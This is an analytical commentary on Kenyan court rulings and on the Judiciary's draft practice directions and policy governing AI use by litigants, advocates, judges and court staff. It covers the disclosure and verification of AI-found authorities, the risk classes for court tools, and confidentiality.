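CIPIT's main criticism is that Chigiti confused a common standard with a common method. Order 2 governs what a pleading contains. Rule 3 requires a summary of the material facts, rule 4 lists matters that a party must plead specifically, and rule 16 requires the signature of the party or an advocate. None of them covers how the signatory produced the text. Rule 14 even forbids technical objections to a pleading's form. If two litigants meet these requirements, their pleadings are uniform in the way that helps a judge, whether or not one of them used a chatbot.

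The rules' silence on AI is weak evidence of a prohibition. Kenya Law's *Civil Procedure Rules* (2010) list their last amendment as February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's public release, so the Rules Committee had no reason to consider it. The rules do expressly authorise some technology. Order 5 rule 22B, on which Savla relied, allows service by email, and Chigiti could have pointed to it. But service needs a rule about which methods count because it determines whether the other side learns of the case. Drafting software has no such effect, since the opponent receives the same signed document either way.

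Chigiti also did not mention Kenya Law's *The Fair Administrative Action Rules, 2024* (2024), which prescribe forms for judicial review, in which a court examines a public body's decisions. Whether or not these rules applied to Savla's motion, they show how rule-makers usually achieve uniformity, by giving everyone the same form to fill in.

The unfair-advantage argument has a factual problem. Chigiti wrote in paragraph 80 that the tools were available only to Savla, but in paragraph 87 that he did not know what they were. If they were ordinary chatbots, the Commission could have used them too, and it also had lawyers. CIPIT reads the argument more charitably, as saying that it is unfair to let one party depart from the rules while the other obeys them. That complaint would be reasonable if Savla had departed from a rule, but Chigiti named none, and in paragraph 81 he attributed the advantage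 to the tools themselves.

Lawyers disagreed publicly within days. Ahmednasir Abdullahi, in a post on X quoted by The Standard, called the decision absurd and asked whether it mattered if someone drafted with AI or a typewriter. "It is none of the court's business," he wrote. The comparison answers the uniformity argument, since nobody thinks a typewriter makes a pleading irregular. It answers a concern about accuracy less well, because a typewriter cannot add a fact or a case its user did not intend. A junior clerk would be a closer comparison, because clerks also make mistakes, and courts hold the person who signs responsible for them.

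Miguna Miguna, another lawyer, defended Chigiti. He compared AI drafting to academic ghostwriting, argued that practitioners must take personal responsibility for what they file, and doubted that AI output is reliable. But academic ghostwriting is wrong because a degree certifies the writer's ability, which a pleading does not do, and most litigants who can afford an advocate pay one to write their pleadings. His point about personal responsibility is better, although Savla had explicitly accepted it.

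Miguna's other argument, that access to advanced AI tools is unequal, deserves more attention. A large law firm can pay for a research service connected to a legal database, while a poor litigant may have only a free chatbot that invents cases. A ban is unlikely to close this gap, because firms have advocates who can rework an AI draft until nobody suspects a machine wrote it. Judges would mostly catch people who cannot rework their drafts this way.

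CIPIT argues that AI may make access to justice more equal for such people. Legal fees and complicated law keep many Kenyans out of court, and a tool that explains the law and writes a readable draft could support the Article 48 right that Chigiti thought AI threatened. Legal aid does not reach everyone who needs it. The International Commission of Jurists' *Access to Justice for Persons with Disabilities in Kenya* (2025) notes, for example, that the Legal Aid Act does not explicitly list persons with disabilities among those eligible, although some may qualify on other grounds.

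CIPIT gives no figures on whether AI improves results for Kenyan litigants in person, and Savla's experience does not answer the question. He won in December, but his opponent had filed nothing. In March he lost an application partly because it lacked standard wording that any advocate's template would have included. CIPIT proposes controlled trials in low-stakes cases to compare AI-assisted motions with conventional ones, which would produce better evidence than either side now has.

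A more persuasive defence of Chigiti than Miguna's would be that the court has difficulty checking what it receives. An advocate who vouches for a document has legal training and risks professional discipline, while a litigant in person has no such training or licence to lose, and may sincerely believe that he has verified an argument he does not understand. The problem is worse for affidavits, where a chatbot can supply plausible details that the signatory then swears to. AI also makes it easier to file documents. Savla produced an originating motion, a further application and an amended motion in ten weeks, and the Commission blamed this for its failure to respond. Opponents, whether public bodies or private individuals, have to read and answer every document, however little effort it took to write.

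These are good reasons for requiring litigants to disclose and verify AI output, and for having judges control repeated filings, but they do not justify banning the tool. Judges can already use their powers over abuse of process and costs against needless applications, whether a person or an AI wrote them. In this case the Commission's lawyers had a strong incentive to find a false citation, and according to Savla they identified none.

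The American decisions that Chigiti quoted also fit this narrower approach. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a lawyer cited a non-existent case supplied by ChatGPT, and the court emphasised the duty to make reasonable inquiries before filing. Chigiti attributed the decision to a New York trial court, but it came from the federal appeals court above it. If Savla checked his papers as he said, he met that duty. The passage Chigiti quoted from *Usherson v. Bandshell* (2020) allows certain penalties only on clear and convincing evidence that someone knowingly filed something materially false or failed to correct it. Chigiti found that Savla had misled the court by his silence, but identified no false statement in the pleadings.

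CIPIT accepts that non-disclosure would have been a stronger ground for criticism, but Chigiti cited no rule that required Savla to disclose his tools in 2025. The draft directions would create that duty for litigants in person. It can work only if courts abandon the position in paragraph 89, because nobody will volunteer a fact that gets their case struck out.

The legal basis for reopening the judgment is also doubtful. Chigiti quoted the grounds on which a court may review its own decision, which include new evidence that the party could not have found earlier with due diligence, and an error obvious from the record without long reasoning. He did not explain which ground applied. If the Commission had the pleadings from October, as Savla said, it could have questioned their authorship then. The use of AI is also hardly obvious from the record. Chigiti also found that the Commission had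 acted promptly, although it applied twelve weeks after the judgment.

Chigiti could have set the judgment aside on a simpler ground, without mentioning AI. The Commission said that it had lost without being heard, and courts sometimes reopen a judgment for that reason, often on condition that the party at fault pays the costs. He would have had to decide whether Savla's email of 4 December reached the Commission and whether the Commission's excuse was good enough.

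### The force of the rulings and their later history

Other High Court judges may disagree with Chigiti, but magistrates have less freedom. Chigiti gave the illegality of AI-drafted pleadings as the reason for his decision, so magistrates would find it harder to dismiss as a passing remark than Mwamuye's statement. A magistrate who follows the ruling could strike out an accurate claim because the claimant admits using a chatbot. One who doubts it could point out that Chigiti identified no breach of Order 2, or that his own order did not end Savla's suit.

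Chigiti invited the Rules Committee to consider amending the Civil Procedure Rules, with public participation, to accommodate AI drafting. He expected AI to become part of Kenyan law once legislators had provided a framework. HapaKenya sees a parallel in the Copyright Tribunal's refusal to protect works produced by AI, but what copyright protects has little bearing on whether a litigant may adopt a machine's draft as his own.

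By early December 2026 the press had reported no appeal against Chigiti's ruling, no review of it, and no later judgment that followed or rejected it. An appeal may have been filed without publicity. Savla also has practical reasons not to appeal. His suit against the Commission is still pending, and if the bar in paragraph 98 is valid, he would have to write the appeal without AI.

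## What the draft practice directions would require of advocates and litigants

The drafts reached the public in stages. On 15 May 2026 Ngugi reported the release of the draft policy without mentioning any practice directions, although these probably existed by then. CIPIT's commentary quotes paragraph 11 of the draft directions, and its footnotes cite other online sources consulted on 13 and 14 May, though CIPIT could have added the quotation later.

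On 20 May the Judiciary replied to a memorandum that the Law Society of Kenya (LSK) had presented in April. The reply listed AI in judicial processes among several areas of reform, according to the LSK's weekly newsletter, *The Legal Insight* (2026). That issue, dated 22 May, contains no call for comments on the drafts, so the LSK either sent its call separately or had not sent it yet. Muthoni quoted from the call in an article of 28 May.

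The validation meeting is harder to date. Lenaola told a technology summit that the Judiciary would "validate" both drafts the next day, but CIO Africa's report of the speech is undated and covers only the announcement. In Kenyan policymaking, validation usually means that officials ask interested groups to endorse a nearly finished draft. If the meeting came before the LSK's call, advocates were commenting on a text the Judiciary already considered close to final, and large changes were less likely.

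### The provisions that have become public

The Judiciary circulated the draft directions to advocates, but the full text does not appear to be online. The Africa Judges and Jurists Forum's *India and Kenya Lead the Way*, an article comparing the two countries' plans, links to the draft policy but not to the directions. Outsiders know the directions only from one sentence quoted by CIPIT, two quoted in the press, and summaries by Radio Generation and Nairobi Law Monthly.

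| Provision | Who it would bind | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI in court documents | Advocates | Press summaries |
| Verify every authority found with AI | Advocates | Press summaries |
| Do not file wholly AI-generated documents without meaningful human review | Advocates | Two quoted sentences |
| Paragraph 11: include the disclosure statement in Annex B | Litigants in person | One quoted sentence, without the form |
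| Duties of judges | Judges and judicial officers | Only the LSK's statement that the directions would guide them |
| Definition of an AI tool | Everyone | Nothing |
| Penalties | Unknown | Nothing |

An advocate who used AI to prepare a pleading, affidavit, witness statement, submissions or any other court document would have to disclose this when filing it. Neither news report explains what the disclosure must contain. One line stating that the advocate used AI might be enough, or the advocate might have to name the tool and identify the passages it produced. Since litigants in person have a form in Annex B, Annex A may well contain one for advocates.

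An advocate who used AI for research would also have to check each authority before relying on it. Radio Generation reports that advocates must "personally" confirm the accuracy of cases, statutes and regulations, which would prevent a senior advocate from leaving the job to a pupil. Nairobi Law Monthly reports that they must verify them "independently", which a pupil could do, but it adds legal principles to the list. Checking principles is more demanding, because an advocate can confirm that a case exists in a minute on Kenya Law but has to read the judgment to confirm what principle it supports.

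The draft directions would bar advocates from filing a document written entirely by AI without "meaningful human review, revision and professional judgment". The draft treats "wholesale adoption" of AI text without independent review as a failure of the judgment that an officer of the court must exercise.

These two sentences do not quite match. The first covers only documents "wholly" generated by AI, so an advocate who wrote the introduction and had a chatbot write the next thirty pages could argue that it did not apply. The second has no such limit and would cover those pages. The first also requires revision, not just review. Read literally, it would put an advocate in breach for reviewing a draft closely and finding nothing to change. The Judiciary presumably does not want advocates to alter correct paragraphs merely to comply, and could avoid the problem by deleting "revision".

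### Litigants in person

Paragraph 11 requires people without an advocate to disclose any use of AI "in the preparation of any document" they file. This threshold is low, since a tenant who asks a chatbot to explain a legal term and then writes her own statement has arguably used AI to prepare it.

The published wording does not require litigants in person to verify anything, and the rule on wholly AI-generated documents begins with the words "An Advocate". Unless Annex B or another paragraph adds a duty, litigants in person could file a document written entirely by a chatbot as long as they disclosed it. People without legal training cannot exercise professional judgment, which is a reason to require less of them, but they can look up a case name on Kenya Law, and the directions should at least ask them to do so.

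Paragraph 11 also implies that litigants in person may use AI, which is hard to reconcile with Chigiti's ruling against Savla that AI-drafted pleadings are illegal. The directions may not be able to override that ruling. Chigiti wanted the Rules Committee to amend the Civil Procedure Rules, and a practice direction ranks below those rules. A judge who agreed with him could hold that a duty to disclose AI drafting does not make it lawful. The Judiciary could remove most of the doubt by adding that disclosed use of AI is not in itself a reason to strike out a document.

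DLA Piper Africa, a network of law firms, raises the separate concern that only qualified advocates should prepare court documents. This may be a good argument against a company that sells AI-written pleadings to the public, but it is a poor one against litigants who draft their own pleadings, because the Civil Procedure Rules let them sign those themselves.

### Definitions, certificates and fines

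The draft policy suggests what the directions might mean by an AI tool. In it, the Judiciary of Kenya defines AI as computer systems that perform tasks typically requiring human intelligence, including pattern recognition and language processing. It defines generative AI more narrowly, as systems that produce text, images or other content from prompts, training data or user inputs. The policy also cites grammar and style tools as an example of third-party AI that court staff may use, so the Judiciary seems to take a broad view of what counts as AI.

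Some reports describe requirements that are not in the policy text published by the Africa Judges and Jurists Forum. Ngugi wrote that a "certificate of human verification" must accompany any AI-assisted filing. Paddy Cheloti, a Nairobi advocate, repeated this in the Law Society of Kenya's *The Advocate Magazine Vol 1 Issue 18* (2026) and told colleagues to prepare for the certificate. Ngugi also mentions help desks at Huduma Centres and rules for bail-assessment tools, neither of which is in the forum's text. Ngugi may have been working from another version, as the forum's copy is labelled "2.0 – V3" and there were probably several.

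Alternatively, the certificate may be a loose description of the disclosure duty in the directions. But the two differ, because an advocate can truthfully disclose using a chatbot even if nobody has checked its output, while a certificate of verification would then be false.

Some coverage of the drafts has also mentioned fines. Neither the policy nor the published extracts from the directions include fines for advocates, and the directions would probably need the support of a statute to create them. These mentions may come from the Advocates Act, which already allows fines.

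Judging by the published extracts, courts would deal with breaches under their existing powers, such as those in the High Court's general rules. A judge could give a litigant who forgot the Annex B form a few days to supply it, and respond more severely to an advocate who concealed the use of AI.

### What already binds advocates

Kenyan advocates already have most of these duties. The Law Society of Kenya's 2017 Code of Standards of Professional Practice and Ethical Conduct requires competence, diligence, honesty and confidentiality, among other things. Beauttah Siganga, who holds the rank of Senior Counsel, argues in the society's magazine that an advocate who files an authority without confirming that it exists and supports the argument already breaches the code.

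This is one lawyer's interpretation, and the magazine states that its articles do not necessarily represent the LSK's position. But it is hard to see how an advocate could competently rely on a judgment without opening it. Martin Wagah, a scientist at the legal software company Haki AI, reaches the same conclusion in the magazine. He argues that an advocate who signs a document vouches that it does not mislead the court, that its citations are real and that she has read the authorities.

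Siganga cites *Rukwaro v Ng'ang'a* [2025] KEHC 11317 (KLR) as a Kenyan warning. In that case, the court said fictitious decisions were mostly the product of AI. This is very probably Magare's judgment in the dispute between Michael Wambugu and James Mwangi, listed under the parties' surnames. If so, Siganga gives the neutral citation that the press left out.

Judges and professional bodies can enforce these duties in several ways:

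- A judge can ignore a false authority, demand an explanation or reject the submissions containing it. Under Order 2 rule 15 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a judge can also strike out a pleading that would delay a fair trial or abuse the court's process. That rule is of limited use here, because advocates mostly cite cases in submissions, which are not pleadings.
- Section 27 of the Civil Procedure Act gives judges wide discretion over costs. In a serious case, a judge can make the advocate pay them personally.
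- The Advocates Act makes every advocate an officer of the court and provides for a Disciplinary Tribunal. The tribunal can admonish, fine or suspend an advocate, or strike the advocate's name off the roll.

Litigants in person can face costs orders, although they do not answer to the tribunal. Anyone who swears an affidavit is responsible for its truth, even if a chatbot drafted it.

The main new duty in the draft directions is therefore disclosure. The duty to verify authorities mostly repeats what advocates already have to do, but spelling it out has some value. The LSK's code dates from 2017 and its duties are general, so an advocate facing discipline today could argue that it was reasonable to trust a commercial research tool that advertises real citations. An express duty to check every authority would make that defence much weaker. Similarly, the sentence on wholesale adoption would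 spare a complainant who proved that the advocate had not reviewed the text from also having to prove that this was unprofessional.

### An example with one invented case

Suppose an advocate represents a shopkeeper whose landlord has changed the locks. The advocate asks a general-purpose chatbot to draft her written submissions and receives eight fluent pages citing five cases. Four are real, but the fifth is *Otieno v Baraka Traders Limited* [2025] KEHC 19318 (KLR), the invented citation whose number belongs to *Savla*.

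Under the draft directions, she would have to look up all five before filing. The search for *Otieno* takes a few minutes and shows that the case does not exist. She then reads the other four and finds that one concerns unpaid rent, not lockouts. If the duty extends to legal principles, as Nairobi Law Monthly reports, she has to remove that case too, or cite it for a point it does support.

Besides deleting the two citations, she has to fix any argument that relies on them. The chatbot may have based a page of argument on what *Otieno* supposedly decided, for example that a landlord must give thirty days' notice before a lockout. She needs to find a real authority for that notice period or drop the claim. After reviewing the rest, she discloses that she used AI, signs the submissions and files them.

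Now suppose she is busy and files the chatbot's draft with a disclosure but no checks. The registry will probably accept it, because staff can see the disclosure but cannot tell from it whether she opened the cases. A week later the landlord's advocate looks up number 19318, finds *Savla* and writes to her.

Her best course is to tell the judge immediately, withdraw the authority and offer to pay for the other side's wasted time. The judge might then decide the application on the remaining cases and order her to pay those costs personally. If she instead insists that the case is real, or asks the chatbot for a copy of the judgment and files whatever it produces, she is deliberately misleading the court. A referral to the Disciplinary Tribunal would then be much more likely, and suspension would be a real possibility.

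The shopkeeper may suffer too. A judge who distrusts the submissions may give less weight to the good cases in them, and in the Wambugu dispute the reported costs order was against the client. The draft directions would be fairer to clients if they encouraged judges to make the advocate pay the costs caused by her failure to check.

The table compares what she could do under the draft and under existing duties.

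| What the advocate does | Draft directions | Existing duties |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the cases, corrects the submissions and discloses the chatbot | Complies | Complies |
| Checks and corrects, but does not disclose | Breaches the disclosure duty | Probably complies |
| Discloses, but does not check | Breaches the verification duty | Falls short on competence and risks misleading the court |
| Neither checks nor discloses | Breaches both duties | Falls short on competence and risks misleading the court |

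The directions would change the result only in the second row, where the submissions are accurate and the court has not been harmed. A judge should treat that breach lightly. Disclosure is more useful when nobody has checked the cases, because it gives the judge and the opposing advocate a reason to look them up. But an advocate who has not checked her cases has the most to gain from not disclosing.

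### Gaps in the wording

The draft policy requires the Judiciary to review the policy and its practice directions at least once a year, so the Judiciary could correct poor wording fairly quickly. Even the published extracts contain several problems, although unpublished paragraphs may deal with some of them.

If ordinary office software counts as an AI tool, nearly every advocate will have to make a disclosure with nearly every document. Word processors suggest the ends of sentences, search engines put AI summaries above their results, and email programs offer to rewrite paragraphs. The Law Society of Kenya puts the number of advocates at more than 27,000, and judges would soon stop reading such routine disclosures. A narrower rule could cover only software that supplies facts, authorities or legal argument, or that writes whole passages. An advocate could then use software to correct her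 spelling without telling the court, but would have to disclose that a chatbot had written her submissions.

The duty to verify authorities also seems to depend on the advocate's own use of AI, since in both press summaries it applies to lawyers who use AI-assisted research. An advocate who copies a false citation from a colleague's old submissions has not used AI, and may not know that the colleague did. The existing duties of competence and honesty still cover this, but it would be simpler for the directions to require advocates to verify every authority, however they found it. Judges would then not need to investigate where a false case came from, a question Magare's judgment apparently left open.

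Affidavits and witness statements need different treatment from submissions because they contain facts that the witness knows and the advocate usually does not. If a chatbot changes a witness's description of a car from "going quite fast" to "travelling at excessive speed", an advocate reviewing the statement may see only better English, but the witness has now accused the driver of going too fast. The advocate will not find this change by checking legal authorities. The witness should have to confirm, in a language they understand, that the final version is their own account.

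The published extracts also contain nothing on client confidentiality. Shamallah Marion, an advocate writing in the LSK's magazine, cites section 134(1) of the Evidence Act, which bars advocates from disclosing privileged communications, and rule 5 of the LSK's code, which protects all client information. An advocate who pastes a client's account of a dispute into a public chatbot may breach both, especially if the company keeps what users type and trains its models on it. Another contributor, Musi Floridah Namusia, argues that entering personal data into an outside AI model without explicit consent may breach the Data Protection Act.

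Siganga considers the position less settled. He says the code was not designed to answer several questions, including whether an advocate may upload confidential documents to a public platform without the client's informed consent, and whether advocates must tell clients and courts that they have used AI. The draft directions answer the last question for courts but, as far as the public extracts show, not for clients. The shopkeeper might therefore learn about the chatbot only by reading the disclosure on her own submissions.

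The draft policy is stricter with court staff, who could not put pleadings into an outside AI tool at all. A clerk would break the policy by asking a public chatbot to summarise an affidavit, even if the advocate had already pasted it into the same chatbot while drafting it. A ban that strict would make little sense for advocates, who need to work with client documents. But the directions could require them to remove names and other identifying details, or to use a service that agrees by contract not to keep the data.

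Disclosure could itself threaten confidentiality. Chigiti complained that he did not know what instructions Savla had given the software. If the directions required advocates to reveal their prompts, those prompts might expose what a client had said about weaknesses in the case, or how the advocate planned to cross-examine witnesses. A one-sentence disclosure naming the tool and describing its role would avoid this.

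The hardest problem is an advocate who signs whatever form the directions require without checking anything. Lawyers sign standard wording every day, and a new declaration could soon become just as routine. It would still have some use if a fake citation were discovered. An advocate who had signed a statement that she read all five cases could not easily call citing *Otieno* an innocent oversight, and a tribunal would have a specific false statement to consider.

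To prevent the error, the directions could require people to show that they had checked their authorities. Advocates could attach a list linking each authority to its page on Kenya Law, with the number of the paragraph they relied on. This would take little extra time for anyone who had read the judgments, and registry staff or the opposing advocate could check an entry in a minute or two. An advocate who had not read them would have to look for each page to complete the list, and would find that *Otieno* was missing. Litigants in person could use the same list, with help from a registry or a Huduma Centre if they needed it.

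Software could do part of this work. Wagah is developing a system called Ledger, which blocks any statement whose exact words it cannot trace to a primary source. He is submitting it for independent evaluation and then plans to add it to his company's products. Its reliability is not yet known. If it works as described, it should catch an invented case or a made-up quotation. It could still let through a genuine quotation from the losing party's argument, so the advocate would still have to read the judgment.

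## What the draft policy would require of judges, court staff and suppliers

The 34-page draft policy covers the Judiciary and its suppliers, not the documents that advocates file. The Judiciary addresses it to judges, magistrates, Kadhis (who apply Muslim law in family and inheritance cases), tribunal members and court staff.

The Judiciary cites six articles of the Constitution in support of the policy. Article 10 sets out national values such as equity and accountability. Articles 31, 50 and 160 protect privacy, fair hearings and judicial independence, and mostly limit what the courts may do with AI. Article 48, on access to justice, both supports and limits the use of AI. The Judiciary expects AI to simplify procedures, but courts would have to consider people with disabilities or little experience of technology. Justice Chigiti relied on the same article to condemn Savla's use of AI.

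The Judiciary also treats Article 159 as a mandate to adopt technology, although the article does not mention technology. The article requires courts not to delay justice, and delay is the main problem the Judiciary hopes AI will reduce.

### Why the courts want AI

Kenya's courts had 579,954 pending cases on 30 June 2026, and 341,412 of them were more than a year old, allAfrica reported, citing the Judiciary's latest annual report. The courts resolved 15,122 more cases than they received that year, so the total is slowly falling. They had only 8,017 employees for 12,079 approved posts.

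The Judiciary proposes to use AI to sort incoming cases and schedule hearings. This could help when a hearing cannot go ahead, if the software finds another case ready to fill the slot. It would help less where the court has too few magistrates.

It will be hard to tell from the national totals whether AI has helped. The Judiciary of Kenya's *The State of the Judiciary and the Administration of Justice* (2025) put the number of cases older than a year at 177,081 in mid-2025. A year later the Judiciary reported 341,412 and described this as a fall of 15.8%, which implies a starting figure of about 405,000. The Judiciary must have changed its definition or counting method. Comparing courts that use a scheduling tool with similar courts that do not would give better evidence.

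The case for using AI is stronger for transcription, because Kenyan judges and magistrates write down the evidence themselves while they listen to it. The draft also proposes using AI to find inconsistencies in legal databases, analyse trends in judgments, and answer questions from people who cannot afford a lawyer.

### The Judiciary's own tools

*Judiciary to roll out AI-powered tool for transcription of court proceedings* (Naliaka, 2024) reported Chief Justice Koome's plan to offer AI transcription to various court stations. A pilot was already running when Lenaola described it at the technology summit. The software transcribes hearings overnight, and the next day staff fill in the gaps, many of which occur because it handles local accents poorly. CIO Africa calls the pilot encouraging but gives no error rate. Lenaola said the Judiciary now intended to open a transcription centre.

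In its commitment to the Open Government Partnership, the Judiciary set a target of delivering human-checked transcripts within 24 hours. It planned to use open-source transcription software from Mozilla and to store data with Google Cloud. The draft policy favours storage in Kenya "where appropriate", so the Judiciary would have to decide whether courtroom recordings may go to servers abroad.

The Judiciary also has a chatbot for the public, although CIO Africa does not report what it can answer. Its planned research tool, Hakimu.ai, is named after the Swahili word for a judge or magistrate. In November 2026 allAfrica reported that the Judiciary had begun piloting a research tool called Mahakama AI, which may be Hakimu.ai renamed or a separate product. The news came from an annual report covering the year to 30 June, so the pilot had probably begun by then, within weeks of the Judiciary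 circulating the draft policy for comment.

### What is known about the survey

In the February 2026 survey, 43.6% of respondents used AI and 72.6% said they feared using it because of hallucinations. These figures are hard to interpret because CIO Africa gives no sample size, response rate or question wording. Lenaola's "colleagues" cannot mean only the seven Supreme Court judges, because no number of judges out of seven gives 43.6%. The closest is three, which gives 42.9%.

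The two percentages add up to 116.2%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% of respondents used AI even though they were afraid of it, which is more than a third of the users.

The figures may come from the Judiciary of Kenya's *Digital & AI Capacity Needs Assessment Survey*, an anonymous questionnaire on skills gaps from its directorate of information and communication technology. This is only a guess, because the questionnaire is undated and its published page has no results. The questionnaire is addressed to the whole Judiciary workforce, so if it is the source, the percentages probably cover clerks and registrars as well as judges.

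The draft would make training mandatory for everyone. The Kenya Judiciary Academy would run a short course on using AI for research and writing, and workshops on topics such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Lenaola told the summit that the Judiciary needed to get over its fear of AI. The fear of hallucinations is sensible, though, and training will do more good if it teaches people to check AI output than if it only reassures them.

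### What the study visits contributed

Of the three countries on the Judiciary's study tour, Brazil has the system most like the Kenyan draft, including its risk classes, although the draft does not cite Brazil as a model. The Kenyan draft would bind judges and staff, unlike the Indian Supreme Court's 2025 white paper, which is only a guide.

According to CIO Africa, Israel is piloting AI in criminal sentencing without a dedicated policy on AI in its courts. Under Kenya's draft policy, such a tool would probably fall into the highest risk class, and a judge could not let it choose the sentence.

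Lenaola said Kenya could move fast because it was learning from countries that had faced the difficulties first. That would be a good reason to publish what the delegation learned, especially about tools that had failed. CIO Africa's summary covers how each country regulates AI but includes little about how well its tools work.

### How a tool would get into the courts

Under the draft, every AI system would go through four stages: planning, development or procurement, deployment, and monitoring. The draft has no transitional rule for tools already in use. The transcription pilot began before the Judiciary circulated the draft, so it is unclear whether the transcription team would have to go back and complete the earlier stages.

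Planning starts with a Judicial AI Impact Assessment, a 13-part form. A team planning a transcription tool would state that the tool turns courtroom audio into text, and explain where it stores the recordings and when it deletes them. The team would give a legal basis for processing personal data and rate the likelihood and impact of seven kinds of risk. For example, a recording might reveal a witness's medical history, or the software might mistranscribe speakers from one region more often than others. For each risk, the team would name someone responsible for reducing it and estimate how much risk would remain.

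The draft also defines a separate data protection impact assessment, which examines risks to privacy, but doesn't require one. The Data Protection Act may still require one. The Judiciary could save its staff some work by designing one form for both assessments.

The AI Governance Committee would review the assessment before approving the project. But the form also calls for test results and feedback from judges and magistrates, which a team cannot have at the planning stage. The Judiciary probably expects teams to update the form later, because the draft prescribes it for periodic reviews too. The draft should state clearly that the committee must approve a tool again after the pilot, when there is evidence of how well it works.

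At the development or procurement stage, the team would assign the tool to a risk class and audit its training data. A transcription tool trained mainly on American speakers might do badly in a Kenyan court, where a witness may switch between English, Kiswahili and another language in one answer. The supplier's contract would have to cover where the data came from, how the supplier tests the tool, and the Judiciary's right to audit it. The Judiciary would prefer suppliers certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Testers would also have to try to make the tool fail, for example by playing a transcription tool overlapping voices or audio from a bad video connection.

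The tool would then go to selected courts for a controlled pilot. The Judiciary would test its accuracy, ease of use and connection to the case management system, and a person would remain responsible for the final record. The draft does not set a minimum accuracy. Someone speaking at 130 words a minute says 7,800 words in an hour, so software that gets 95% of words right would make 390 mistakes. Most would be harmless, but dropping "not" from "I did not see him" would reverse the evidence.

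Staff who fill in gaps will not necessarily catch that mistake, because a wrong word in a fluent sentence does not stand out on the page as a gap does. The only reliable way to find it is to listen to the recording again. A good pilot would therefore count errors that change the meaning, separately for different languages and regions. It would also measure how long corrections take, and compare the result with a judge's handwritten notes, which also contain mistakes and omissions.

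Once the tool was in general use, the Judiciary would keep testing its performance and checking for bias. It would record problems in a risk register, along with the remedy and the officer responsible. If a software update made the tool worse at recognising Luo names, staff would log the incident, investigate it and report it to the committee. The draft does not require them to tell the parties whose hearings were affected, even if someone had lost an appeal because of a faulty transcript.

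The draft provides for an annual review of the policy. It also refers to a timetable with deliverables and performance indicators in Appendix F, but the published text ends with Appendix E. Without the timetable, nobody outside the Judiciary can tell when each stage is due to start.

### The three risk classes

The risk class determines how closely the Judiciary would supervise a tool.

| Class | Tools named in the draft | Main controls |
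|---|---|---|
| High | Tools that help with legal interpretation, reviewing evidence or predicting outcomes | Verification of every output, bias audits, and authorisation by the Judicial Service Commission or Chief Registrar |
| Medium | Scheduling, document management and anonymisation | Use for administration only, quarterly accuracy checks and restricted access |
| Low | Analytics, communication bots and workflow automation | Basic caution, and review of outputs before sharing them |

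The draft's risk table does not list transcription. Elsewhere, the draft defines a high-risk system as one that may significantly affect legal rights, judicial processes or access to justice. Transcription of testimony fits that definition, because judges on appeal usually depend on the written record. Transcription also looks like an administrative tool, which would put it in the medium class. The Judiciary could reasonably treat transcripts of evidence as high-risk and transcripts of staff meetings as low-risk.

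The public chatbot, by contrast, falls in the low-risk class because it is a communication bot. But if it tells a litigant that she has sixty days to appeal when she has thirty, she may lose her right to appeal, which makes it a high-risk system under the draft's own definition. The Judiciary could fix both cases by classifying tools according to the harm an error would cause and keeping the named tools only as examples.

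The draft is unclear about how far judges may rely on decision-support tools, which it classes as high-risk. It allows judges to use them but labels them "Prohibit Reliance" and explains that AI must not replace judicial reasoning. Under another provision, judges must verify AI output before relying on it, so the Judiciary evidently accepts some reliance. The most sensible reading is that a judge may use the output after checking it but must reach the decision independently.

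Checking the tool's output works well for legal research, because the judge can open a suggested case on Kenya Law and read it. It works less well for a summary of evidence, because the judge has to read all the evidence to confirm that nothing was left out, and so saves little time. Predictions are close to impossible to check. If software estimates a 70% chance that an accused person will miss trial, the judge can check the facts that went into the estimate but not whether 70% is right, and may still be influenced by the number. The Judiciary would do better to ban predictions about individual cases, at least until it has good evidence that judges can use them without deferring to them.

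The draft comes close to such a ban by accident. A second table rates automation bias as an "intolerable" risk, and the draft prohibits any tool with an intolerable risk. Every decision-support tool carries some risk of automation bias, so a literal reader could conclude that the whole high-risk class is illegal. The Judiciary presumably means to ban a tool only if the risk is still intolerable after training and other safeguards.

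### Rules for ChatGPT and other outside tools

Judges and staff could use outside AI tools for administration, research and help with drafting, provided they entered no confidential, privileged or personally identifiable court data. The draft's examples are meeting agendas, internal memoranda and grammar checks on documents for the public.

The draft policy would bar judges and court staff from using these tools on case files, evidence, witness statements, undelivered judgments or internal deliberations. They also could not upload pleadings, use AI to draft a judgment, or ask it to interpret or predict the outcome of a pending case. They would have to verify everything the tool produced and take their legal references from statutes, judgments or official law reports.

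A judge deciding the shopkeeper's lockout application could ask a chatbot what notice a Kenyan landlord must generally give before changing the locks. If the chatbot named a case, she would have to find and read the case before citing it. She could not paste in the advocates' submissions and ask for a summary, or describe the dispute and ask who should win.

These rules address the danger that worried Lenaola most, a court citing an invented case. They also protect litigants, who must give the court their private information. But three parts of the wording would cause problems.

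The compliance checklist bars AI from drafting, assisting with, summarising or editing judgments. A judge could use a grammar tool on a speech, but not to find a missing comma in a judgment. Some judges will have such a tool built into their word processor and may break the rule without noticing. The Judiciary could permit spelling and grammar checks on a secure system and still prohibit software from writing the reasons for a decision.

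The draft also leaves unclear whether a judge may put published judgments into a chatbot. It specifically protects judgments "yet to be delivered", which implies that a judge could ask a chatbot to summarise one already on Kenya Law. But the ban on uploading "other case-related materials" seems to cover published judgments too. There is little reason to keep a public document out of a chatbot, as long as the judge reads the original before citing it.

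The draft's most serious problem is that it bars third-party tools from processing evidence and makes no exception for Judiciary suppliers that the committee has approved. It defines third-party tools as those that outside vendors develop and operate and that users reach through external platforms, including cloud services. Read literally, this would prevent the Judiciary from hiring a company to transcribe testimony on the company's own servers. A version of Hakimu.ai that sent case files to an OpenAI or Cohere model over the internet would break the same rule.

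The Judiciary could avoid the conflict by running open-source software on its own machines, which would be one advantage of the planned Mozilla software. Otherwise it needs to distinguish a free public chatbot from a service under a contract that prohibits the supplier from reusing court data. The impact assessment form already includes a question about such a contract, so the drafters probably intended this distinction.

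### Who would enforce the policy

The ICMS Committee would serve as the AI Governance Committee. It would approve each system, set the direction for AI in the courts, monitor compliance and receive the incident reports. The Judiciary would base its programme for evaluating AI within the same committee, with support from its performance management directorate. If a tool the committee had approved turned out badly, the committee would be judging its own decision.

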